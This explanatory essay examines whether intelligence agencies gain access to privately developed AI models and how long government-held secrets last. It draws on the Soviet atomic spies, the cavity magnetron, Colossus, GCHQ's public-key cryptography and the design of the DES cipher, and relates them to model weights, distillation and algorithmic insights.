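# Intelligence agencies' access to privately developed AI, and how quickly government-held technology leaks

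## The two claims and how to measure them

Intelligence agencies gather information for governments about foreign states, armed groups and individuals, much of it in secret. During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments funded and guarded many of the technologies that gave these agencies an advantage. The most capable artificial intelligence models, however, are built by private companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell access to them. It is therefore an open question whether the agencies obtain what the companies have, and how long a government could keep this kind of technology to itself.

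Two claims are common. The access claim is that a technology a company holds is likely to reach national intelligence agencies. The slow-leak claim is that a technology a government holds may take years to reach anyone outside that government.

The two claims can both be true, even though one suggests that secrets escape easily and the other that they don't, because the recipients differ. In the access claim, the recipient is the company's own government, which can buy the technology, ask for it, or pass a law to obtain it. In the slow-leak claim, the recipients are rivals, foreign states and the public, who have none of these powers over the holder and must steal the technology, work it out for themselves or wait. Both claims can even be true of the same technology at different times, as when an agency obtains it from a company early, improves it in secret, and keeps the improved version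 for years.

The claims also differ in strength. The access claim uses "likely", which is about proportion, so testing it requires counting the technologies that agencies wanted and did not get as well as those they got. The slow-leak claim uses "may", which is much weaker, so a single secret that lasted thirty years is enough to make it true. It becomes informative only with figures on what share of government secrets last, how long they last, and whom they are kept from.

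### What can pass from a holder to a recipient

"Having" a technology can mean at least four things, and they spread at different speeds. A recipient may learn only that the technology is possible, learn the idea behind it, get a working copy, or become able to make and improve it.

Simply knowing that a technology can be built is more valuable than it seems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had done military research during the Second World War, thought this was the most valuable piece of information about the atomic bomb. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he reasoned that scientists who know a problem has an answer attack it differently and are already "some fifty per cent" of the way there, though the figure was not a measurement. On this view, the only secret about the bomb that the United States might have kept was that one could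 be built, and it revealed this by using one. An article from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, likewise treats Hiroshima as the key disclosure, after which any large industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually make atomic bombs.

The idea behind a technology is whatever its makers can put into words, equations or drawings, so spies can photograph it and couriers can carry it. The ability to make the technology is harder to move because part of it is tacit knowledge, practical skill that documents do not convey and that a recipient must learn by doing or from someone who already has it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on bomb designers' recollections to argue that such skill is crucial to nuclear weapons. They even suggested that if design work stopped and no new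 generation learned the skill, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iran struggled to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Nobody had told the technicians to wear fabric gloves, so they assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to wreck a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, after losing what Carrigan puts at a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore delay a capable recipient without stopping it, and the length of the delay depends on how many such gaps there are.

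For AI, the working copy needs to be divided into finer categories, because a customer can use a model without possessing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. An agency or a thief might have any of the following.

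| Form | Where the weights are | What the recipient can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through the company's service | On computers the company controls | Send requests and receive answers | Watch the use, refuse requests, end access |
| A copy running on a government network | On machines inside that network | Use the model on material that may not leave the network | Set terms by contract, supply or withhold updates |
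| The weights themselves | With the recipient | Run the model, retrain it, strip out its restrictions | Very little |
| The training method | Nowhere, until the recipient trains a model | Build new models, given chips, data and engineers | Stay ahead by finding better methods |

The most important government network here is a classified one, which has no connection to the public internet and which officials have approved for secret material. Having a copy of the model there does not automatically give the agency free use of the weights, because contracts and technical locks can let its staff query the model while preventing them from extracting or altering it. Each installation is still one more place to guard. RAND counted at least five settings in which weights need protection. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists them as training, research, internal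 deployment, public deployment through a programming interface, and deployment on a customer's premises.

Some companies settle the question of who has access by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. An intelligence agency, a rival firm and a foreign army can all get such a model on the same day.

Distillation falls between using a model and possessing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and notes that developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. An outsider can do the same with answers from a public service, copying part of the stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights.

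The training method consists largely of algorithmic insights, meaning methods and design know-how that make AI training or use more efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that stolen weights give a thief a usable model at once, with no further research, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before publication would have gained no model, but could have made each of their later models much more useful. This benefit depends on the thief having the chips, data and engineers to train a model.

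Insights also leak differently from weights. Weights are a file that a company can secure in a few places, while an insight may be in code, in documents and in the memory of everyone who works with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and its size. Some of the most important insights are short enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. Outsiders can even infer some from a product's visible behaviour, as in Wiener's point about possibility.

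### How a technology moves

Three routes lead mainly to the holder's own government. The simplest is purchase, in which an agency pays for a product, service or licence like any other customer. Under legal compulsion, a statute or court order obliges the company to hand something over. In voluntary disclosure, the company shares what it has because it sees a benefit or a duty in doing so. The San Jose Mercury News' *Silicon Valley long has had ties to military, intelligence agencies* (2013) reported that McAfee and other security firms had shared information on computer viruses and attacks with American officials, who gave the industry some of their own knowledge in return.

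Access to a company's data is different from access to its technology. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, made public files that included an account of PRISM, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. According to Fortune's *Spying is great business as long as it stays secret* (2013), the files described how the agency could obtain data from several of the largest American communications and technology companies, all of which denied giving it "direct access". Whatever the exact arrangement, the agency received information about customers. This shows that a channel between companies and agencies existed, but it is weaker evidence that designs or software passed through it.

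Outsiders mostly depend on other routes. Theft covers spying, hacking into computer networks and employees leaving with copies. Capture happens when others obtain a technology because its owner used it, as when an army abandons a machine on a battlefield or a hacking program remains on a victim's computer. Declassification is a government's decision to release a secret, often on a timetable. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies.

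Independent rediscovery occurs when an outsider finds the same thing without any information from the holder. Cottier (2022), in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, calls this multiple discovery and says it is common because the two finders have probably drawn on the same earlier work. Wiener saw it happen within a single country's war effort, when three military projects that secrecy kept apart each had to solve the same type of integral equation from scratch. He estimated the resulting delay at six months to a year, probably more.

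Software flaws are especially open to rediscovery because the flawed program is on millions of computers, where anyone can examine it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and an exploit is a program that uses such a flaw. Agencies keep stocks of zero-days. Defenders of the practice argue that once the world's messages are strongly encrypted, flaws in the devices are the only way left to reach a target (Fortune, 2016). But an agency cannot stop others from finding the same flaw, because it is in someone else's product.

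Strictly, a leak is any unauthorised passage of a secret technology out of its holder's control, so only theft, capture and unauthorised disclosure count among these routes. Rediscovery also ends the holder's monopoly, but without a leak. The slow-leak claim could therefore fail even for a government that guarded its secret perfectly.

### Lag, and why known cases mislead

Both claims can be measured by lag, the time between the first holder having a working technology and a named second party having it. Measuring lag requires specifying who the second party is and what it must have. The world learned that an atomic bomb was possible within weeks of the first test in 1945, a lag of almost nothing. Soviet spies had taken written designs before the test, so the lag for the designs was negative. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, a lag of four years.

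The choice of which recipient to count can matter as much. Peter Swire, a lawyer who had served on President Obama's review of surveillance, wrote in Just Security in 2015 that when Soviet spies obtained American secrets during the Cold War, the leaks went to the Soviet Union and not to the general public. Such a secret reached Moscow quickly but may have taken much longer to reach the newspapers. Dating leaks by their first appearance in print will therefore overstate by years how long the holder kept them secret.

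AI adds a difficulty, because the leader does not stand still. There is seldom one invention to date; there is a moving front, and a follower some way behind it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses what it terms calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If a follower reaches in July what the leader reached in January, the calendar lag is six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* the follower's rate of progress is the sum of two parts,

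$$\dot{F}_B = \text{own research} + \delta \, \max(F - F_B,\ 0),$$

where *F* is the leader's level, *F_B* the follower's, and δ the speed at which knowledge developed at the leading edge spreads. The second part grows with the gap, so a leader that pulls away also has more for the follower to absorb. The model starts from a lag of six months, which is an assumption and not a finding. Nor does a constant number of months mean a constant gap: if progress speeds up, the same six months cover more ground.

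Leaked technology also loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model two years later takes an eighth of the computing power used to train it. A training method kept secret for two years may have been surpassed by the time it leaks.

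Even with all this settled, a list of known cases understates the typical lag because it omits the secrets that are still kept. Suppose a government once had ten secret technologies. Six came out, after 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 and 16 years, and four are still secret after 20. A historian who works from published cases sees only the six and finds a median lag of 4.5 years. The other four lags are unknown but exceed 20 years, so they rank last, and the median of all ten is 12.5 years, midway between 9 and 16.

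The historian cannot correct for this because the correction depends on how many secrets remain hidden. If two were hidden instead of four, the median would be 7 years. With six it would be over 18 years, and with eight it would be over 20, though its exact value would still be unknown. The average is even harder to calculate because it requires an exact value for every case. The median is therefore the better summary, and any median drawn from leaked secrets alone is a lower bound if the leaks are correctly dated.

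Swire's own thesis has this problem. He argued that the "half-life" of secrets, in effect this same median, was falling sharply, so that secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more were coming out much sooner. His reasons are plausible, and include the ease of publishing on the internet and agencies' reliance on technical staff with little loyalty to secrecy. But his evidence is a series of exposures, which alone can't show what fraction of secrets leaked. Recent leaks are also bound to look quick, because any leak of a 2023 technology recorded by the end of 2026 must have happened within four years.

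Undetected thefts cause an error in the opposite direction. The stolen secrets are still counted as kept, which makes the holder look better at secrecy than it is.

Comparisons between governments and companies suffer from the same gap in the record. In a 2019 forum debate, *Has government or industry had greater past success in maintaining really powerful technological secrets?*, one participant conceded that companies might have many more powerful secrets than he knew of because they had kept them well. For the access claim, the record is missing both successes and failures. A company that kept an invention from its government has no reason to advertise it. An agency that obtained one has good reason to stay quiet, and the public learned of PRISM because Edward Snowden copied the files.

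## Wartime secrets, 1939–1955: the atomic bomb, radar and codebreaking machines

Second World War secrets have fewer of these gaps than most. Britain and the United States have released many of their files, and records from Soviet archives show what Moscow's agents obtained. This section compares three secrets: the atomic bomb, the electronic valve behind compact radar, and the machines that helped Britain read German ciphers.

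### The atomic bomb

The United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bomb in the secret Manhattan Project. It exploded the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb about 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. The Soviet device was virtually identical in design to the Trinity one, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history.

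Moscow first heard of the atomic bomb project in September 1941, according to OSTI, almost a year before the US Army set up its organisation to build the bomb. The likely source was John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary, though he later denied it. Another warning came from Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who noticed, without any help from spies, that British and American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin about the danger in April 1942.

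The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain. He offered his services in late 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist there, volunteered separately in 1944. Others supplied reactor data, plant designs and a few physical samples. *Notes on Dark Sun* records that Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the Soviet secret police's atomic espionage department after the war, found "about 10,000 pages" of reports in the department's safes.

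The bomb design was among the most important items. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but this form of uranium makes up less than 1% of the natural metal and is very hard to separate. Reactors can turn the rest into plutonium, which needs a more difficult design called implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core. Squeezing works because the critical mass, the amount needed for a chain reaction, falls with the square of the density:

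$$M_c \propto \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

Doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. Fuchs and Hall both described implosion. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that in October 1945 a detailed plan reached Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom Stalin had put in charge of the Soviet bomb.

Yuli Khariton, the scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that his team had sketches without all the calculations, so they redid every sum to make sure the material was not disinformation. They were also working on their own bomb and did not want to abandon it. Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the country's greatest physicist, complained to Stalin that the American way was long and expensive. Hiroshima and worsening relations with Washington led the Soviets to copy the American design, because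 they knew it worked.

The Soviet scientists evidently copied the American design to reduce the risk of failure. Khariton recalled that they dreaded what would happen to them if the first test failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a research report that looks to this history for lessons about AI, adds that the design was less likely to be an American trick because two spies had supplied it. Two years after the first test, Khariton's team exploded a bomb of their own design that was smaller and, he said, twice as powerful, so they could evidently have managed without copying.

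### What the stolen papers could not supply

The Soviet bomb programme's worst shortage was uranium. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply and kept this control highly secret. The Soviet position was poor, according to Mellor's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021). A large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. The secret police then took over the mines and used prisoners to work them, but in spring 1945 the police could count only 430 tons of available ore. The programme stalled until the Soviet Union gained access to deposits in Czechoslovakia and occupied Germany. By the Soviets' own account, uranium acquired around the end of the war saved them at least a year.

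The stolen plutonium bomb design helped the Soviet Union cope with its uranium shortage. Low-grade Soviet ore was adequate for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for the simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the West undermined its attempt to control uranium by failing to protect its information.

The dates of the first reactors suggest that much of the delay was industrial. The first American chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942. The first Soviet one followed on 25 December 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum. That lag of just under 49 months was almost the same as the lag for the bomb. The Americans took about 31 and a half months to get from chain reaction to test, and the Soviets took about 32, although they had a tested design before they began. The design could not speed up plutonium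 production, and the Soviets did not get a production reactor working satisfactorily until autumn 1948.

In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the American government published some of the bomb's engineering in an official account, the Smyth Report. The report left out a good deal, but Soviet engineers used it as a guide to methods of separating uranium isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. Spies filled some of the gaps. The 49 months between the first American and Soviet tests therefore reflect theft, deliberate publication and the Soviet Union's own work, and no one can cleanly separate their effects.

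### How much time spying saved

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project vary with what people think was hard about building a bomb. OSTI puts the saving at 12 to 18 months or more, and Khariton put it at two or three years. His figure deserves some weight because he had good reason to play down the spies' role. He gave the interview partly out of anger at former KGB officers who claimed credit for the later hydrogen bomb. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov also rejected the claim that intelligence officers, rather than physicists, had produced the first Soviet bomb.

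The historian Alex Wellerstein is more doubtful that anyone can calculate how much time the spying saved the Soviets. In a reply to a reader of Wellerstein (2015), *Why spy?*, he observed that the Soviets redid all the work independently, and that most of the labour in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. The spies had some information on those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of them for themselves.

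*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* examines the same question at greater length and estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union about two to three years. It starts with the historian David Holloway's judgement that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. It acknowledges that this appears to be an informed guess rather than the output of a model, and defers to Holloway only modestly, on the grounds that he has studied the Soviet programme most thoroughly. Gordin's book on the end of the American monopoly suggests that checking the stolen data may have taken as much time as the data saved. The paper responds that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which is plausible but leaves open whether design was what delayed the Soviets.

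These accounts mostly agree that the Soviet Union would have built the bomb within a few years even without spying. It had strong schools of physics before the war, which Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, rank with the best in the world. They write for the institute that grew out of the Soviet project and are hardly neutral, but Holloway also describes Soviet science as strong. If spying saved one to three years, the American monopoly would have lasted roughly five to seven years without it, instead of four.

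American officials expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five years in 1946. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the probable date. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and the state of Soviet industry, but he did not allow for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to build a bomb. Governments may therefore be poor judges of how long their secrets will last.

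A government may not know that it has lost a secret. Wellerstein points out that Groves's security men tapped telephones and opened letters but caught no spy at Los Alamos. Anyone listing well-kept secrets in 1948 would have included the design of the bomb, because Fuchs did not confess until January 1950 and Hall's role became public only in the 1990s.

### Lessons drawn for AI

The analogy between the atomic bomb and AI is popular. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that use it. Some policy proposals even call for an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is unusual in drawing its lessons from the atomic spies, and it describes those lessons as tentative.

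How much a rival could gain by stealing AI secrets depends on what drives progress. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing methods will produce transformative AI if developers make the models large enough. If this is true, the leader's advantage lies in hardware and money, and stolen ideas are worth less, though spies could pass on engineering details, as they did for uranium plants. If progress depends instead on a few new insights, a spy could give a rival the AI equivalent of the atomic bomb's implosion method in a short message.

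Tacit knowledge is harder to steal. The study's main example is research taste, the sense of which problems are worth attempting. A state could try to acquire it by bringing its spies home to work, but the Soviets did not fully trust those they brought back and made limited use of them.

Spies' motives may also change. Ideology motivated most of the atomic spies, and fewer than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees were enough to leak its secrets. According to the study, nationalism and the belief that software should be open to everyone are likely to matter more for AI. So is money, because private companies do most of the work and the penalties for stealing from them are lower than those for betraying a wartime weapons programme.

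Its last set of lessons is about safety. In one model of technological races, a leader with a comfortable lead can put effort into precautions. Spying shrinks the lead and makes the competitors more hostile, so the study argues that people worried about AI accidents have reason to oppose spying whichever side they favour. It also acknowledges another model in which a close race is sometimes safer, because a follower that is far behind may take more risks. Secrecy has drawbacks too. It can hide a system's dangers from people who might have noticed them, strict vetting can drive away careful researchers, and secrecy rules tend to outlive their purpose.

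The study also argues that a few years can matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet atomic weapons would deter the Americans. Getting the bomb earlier may therefore have led to an earlier Korean War. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it concerns a single decision that had several causes.

One commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objected to its advice on safety, arguing that a leader without spies cannot know it is ahead, so it would have to assume that its rival was at least level and cut precautions to the minimum. The objection is a good one, and the nuclear record does not settle it. The history is also hard to apply to AI because a stolen bomb design still left the Soviets to build reactors and find uranium, whereas stealing a model's weights is closer to stealing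 the plutonium.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union caught up faster on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms and releases far more energy than an atomic bomb. The United States exploded its first large fusion device on 1 November 1952, but it was the size of a building and useless as a weapon. Nine months later, in August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, though much of its energy came from fission and its design limited its yield. The Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb, which can be made almost as powerful as its builders want, in November 1955, about 37 months after the American test.

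Spying explains little of this. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, but they did not work. Khariton told Higgins that the information was "all wrong" and that his colleagues developed the hydrogen bomb independently. The dates support him on the main point, since the Americans found the two-stage design in 1951, after Fuchs had gone to prison. The Soviets were quicker this time because they already had the reactors, the uranium and a team that had built a bomb, advantages that better security over the new idea could not remove.

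### The cavity magnetron

Early radar used long radio waves, which needed large aerials and gave blurred results. Aerials for shorter waves would fit on an aircraft, but no valve could produce such waves with enough power. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, ran a valve that could. Their cavity magnetron was a copper block with holes cut into it. Electrons circling inside the block produced strong waves about ten centimetres long.

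Britain lacked the factories to exploit the cavity magnetron fully. In September 1940, about seven months after its invention, a scientific mission led by Sir Henry Tizard voluntarily took a sample to Washington, hoping for American industrial help in return. Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the sample in October and soon made copies. Because the British supplied a working device and people who understood it, the Americans faced few of the doubts that slowed Khariton's team.

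Germany obtained the magnetron by capture. British ships had used it since 1941 and night fighters since 1942, at sea or over friendly territory, without losing one to the enemy. H2S radar used the magnetron to show bomber crews a rough map of the ground below. British officials argued for months about whether to fly it over Germany, because bombers would certainly crash there and tests had shown that an explosive charge could not reliably destroy the magnetron's copper block. Bombers first used H2S over Germany on the night of 30 January 1943. A few nights later a bomber carrying the set came down near Rotterdam, and German engineers recovered the magnetron.

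The secret had lasted three years, but only days once the British used the magnetron over enemy territory. Possessing the valve did not immediately give Germany an equivalent radar. German firms had a receiver in service later in 1943 that could detect H2S, but their own radar based on the copied magnetron reached only a few night fighters, in the last months of the war. Detecting the British sets was easier than building an equivalent, and more urgent for a defender.

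Two Soviet engineers, Alekseev and Malyarov, had built a similar valve in the 1930s and described it in a Soviet journal in 1940, and Japanese engineers had also developed one. German radar planners had largely given up on such short wavelengths, and they learned that the effort would pay off only from a wrecked bomber. Wiener considered this kind of secret the most valuable.

### Colossus and Ultra

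Britain's codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park read several German ciphers. Enigma, a portable machine, protected most everyday military traffic, and electromechanical devices called bombes helped find its settings. The Germans used a more complex teleprinter cipher, which the British called Tunny, for messages between Hitler's headquarters and senior commanders. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, designed Colossus to help break it. Colossus used about 1,600 valves, and later about 2,400, to compare streams of characters at high speed and find statistical traces left by the cipher. It began work on real messages in February 1944, and Bletchley had ten of the machines by the end of the war. The British called the intelligence from all this work Ultra.

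The public heard almost nothing about the codebreaking machines for three decades. After the war the British dismantled most of them, Flowers burned his drawings on orders, and thousands of staff kept silent. F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a popular book on Ultra in 1974. The government released photographs of Colossus in 1975, more than 31 years after its first use. In the meantime, historians of computing had credited ENIAC, an American machine that the US Army announced in 1946, as the first large electronic computer.

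The Soviet Union knew much of this far earlier. Cairncross, the probable source of the first atomic report, worked at Bletchley Park from 1942 to 1943 and passed deciphered German messages to his Soviet handlers, including some relevant to the coming battle of Kursk. Moscow could therefore tell within about a year of the first Tunny successes that Britain was reading high-level German traffic. Cairncross left before Colossus was running, so his access is not evidence that the Soviets knew of the machine. They could have known what traffic the British were reading without being able to build the equipment used to read it.

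Britain had reasons to keep its codebreaking secret after 1945. Other countries still used cipher machines, and British agencies went on intercepting messages, much as American officials turned wartime cable censorship into peacetime interception. A public account would have warned future targets. The Soviet Union had no reason to publicise what it knew, because doing so would have exposed its agents.

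### Why some secrets lasted longer

The lags look contradictory until the recipients stand beside them.

| Secret | First working use | Who had what, and when | Main route | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet Union, a tested bomb, August 1949 | Theft and its own industry | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | Soviet Union, a two-stage bomb, November 1955 | Independent work | 37 months |
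| Cavity magnetron | February 1940 | United States, a working sample, September 1940 | Voluntary disclosure | 7 months |
| Cavity magnetron | February 1940 | Germany, a recovered sample, February 1943 | Capture | 36 months |
| Breaking of Tunny | 1942 | Soviet Union, deciphered messages, by mid-1943 | Theft | About a year |
| Colossus | February 1944 | The public, photographs, 1975 | Declassification | Over 31 years |

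The number of people involved matters less than it first appears to. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and Bletchley Park about 10,000, yet a handful of volunteers betrayed each. Suppose that one insider in 5,000 is willing to spy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one spy among *n* people is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^n,$$

or about 18% for a staff of 1,000 and 86% for one of 10,000. At 100,000 a leak is practically certain. The rate is invented, but it shows why a large project can keep quiet in public for decades and still fail against a foreign service that needs only one recruit.

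The cases differ more clearly in the physical evidence that use in the field left behind. Aircraft that used a magnetron carried it in flight, so the enemy could recover one from a crash. Atomic explosions produce fallout, which let American scientists detect the Soviet test in 1949. Reading an enemy's messages leaves him no physical evidence. The British also disguised their use of Ultra, for instance by sending a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about, so that the convoy's crews would have another explanation for the attack that followed.

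How quickly a secret leaks may depend most on how hard rivals try to get it. OSTI found that neither German nor Japanese spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Germany tried to build a spy network in the United States but quickly lost most of its agents. The Soviet Union spent far more on espionage and had sympathisers inside the laboratories, and it obtained the design before the first bomb went off. The project's guards and rules were the same in each case, so the outcome depended largely on who was spying.

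## Secret mathematics and optics, 1970–1998

Between 1970 and 1998 Britain and the United States had several ideas in mathematics and optics years before open science did, and they lost nearly all of these leads to independent rediscovery. Mathematical secrets are hard to protect because outsiders can discover them by thinking about the same problem. They are also easy to use. A rival that obtains a bomb design still needs uranium, but anyone who has a mathematical idea can use it with a pencil or an ordinary computer.

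### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Armed forces printed lists of keys and sent them out under guard. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, argued in an internal report that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary. A receiver could give everyone the means to encrypt a message and keep the means to decrypt it secret. Ellis showed that such a system could exist, but had no practical way to build one.

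His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one almost four years later. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends out only the product. This is essentially the method now called RSA, and small numbers are enough to show how it works.

Suppose the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11. She announces their product, 33, and a public exponent, 3. She also works out a private exponent, 7, which fits because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To send her the number 4, anyone can cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder:

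$$4^3 = 64 = 1 \times 33 + 31.$$

The coded message is 31. The receiver raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder:

$$31^7 = 27{,}512{,}614{,}111 = 833{,}715{,}579 \times 33 + 4.$$

She has the 4 back. An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31, but needs the two primes to work out the 7. Splitting 33 into primes is easy, but nobody has published a way to split the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Cocks used the product as the public exponent, which in this example gives the same coded messages as 3. The arithmetic dates from the eighteenth century, so an outsider could find the method without any document, sample or material from GCHQ.

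In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, added a scheme that resembles posting a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it. The receiver adds her own lock and sends it back. The sender then removes his lock and posts the box again, and the receiver opens hers. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson uses powers of numbers in place of locks. He concedes that the method is wasteful, since the two sides transmit three bits for every bit of message, compared with two in Cocks's scheme, and that it is safe only until someone finds a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem.

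Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the public-key idea in November 1976, along with a key-agreement method that uses much the same mathematics as Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA in 1977. GCHQ had therefore been ahead by nearly seven years on the principle but by only three to four on the method. Its lead shrank because its staff took 46 months to get from Ellis's principle to Cocks's method, while outsiders took less than a year once the principle was in print.

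GCHQ kept silent for another two decades, as Britain had about Colossus. In December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, the agency published the first of six papers online, all written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, questioned GCHQ's account, but Diffie accepted that it had made the same invention in parallel. The NSA's tribute to Diffie, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, also credits the British work.

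GCHQ got less out of the idea than the outsiders did. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British did not see it as an answer to the problem of managing keys and never thought of digital signatures. He overstates the point about keys, because Cocks opens his note by saying that the method does away with shared key lists. His point about signatures is stronger. If the receiver in the example applies her private exponent to the number 4, she gets 16, and anyone can use the public exponent to check that 16 turns back into 4. Only she could have produced the 16, so it works as a signature. An army whose members already shared keys had much less need for signatures than businesses dealing with strangers.

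### The DES cipher

The longest lead of the period began at IBM. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked the company how to protect the messages that control cash machines, and IBM set up a group under Walter Tuchman to develop a cipher for banking. The US National Bureau of Standards also wanted a cipher, for government computers, and invited proposals in 1973. The early offers were poor, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an official history that the NSA originally classified as top secret. The NSA began designing its own cipher. Then it learned of Tuchman's work, gave him a security clearance and brought him in to work on the cipher jointly.

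NSA officials disagreed about whether to help. A good public cipher might protect foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered how much the Soviet Union was learning from the telephone calls of American officials and defence firms, so it decided to help while limiting the damage. Its staff worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against any attack faster than trying every key, while pressing for a key short enough that someone with a very large budget could try them all. They asked for 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys, so removing eight made an exhaustive search 256 times easier.

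The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, became official in 1977. The government published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. Academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in it, and a Senate inquiry that cleared the agency did little to reassure them.

IBM had in fact kept a strength of its design secret. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known by 1974 of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to resist it.

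DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. Each round compares half of the block with part of the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result then passes through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and gets a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt both.
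2. The key cancels out. Suppose that parts of the two messages are 1011 and 0010, which differ by 1001. Combining each with the key 0110 gives 1101 and 0100, which still differ by 1001, and any other key would leave the same difference. The attacker therefore knows what difference enters an S-box without knowing the key.
3. S-boxes treat differences unevenly. For the input difference 110100, a perfectly even table would produce each of the 16 possible output differences equally often. The first S-box in DES produces only eight of them, and one, 0010, comes from a quarter of the possible input pairs.
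4. The attacker strings such likely differences together from round to round. The chance that a pair of messages follows the whole pattern is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box, so it is tiny, and he needs an enormous number of pairs.
5. When a pair comes out with the predicted final difference, it has probably followed the pattern. Only some values of the key bits are consistent with that, and with enough such pairs the right values stand out.

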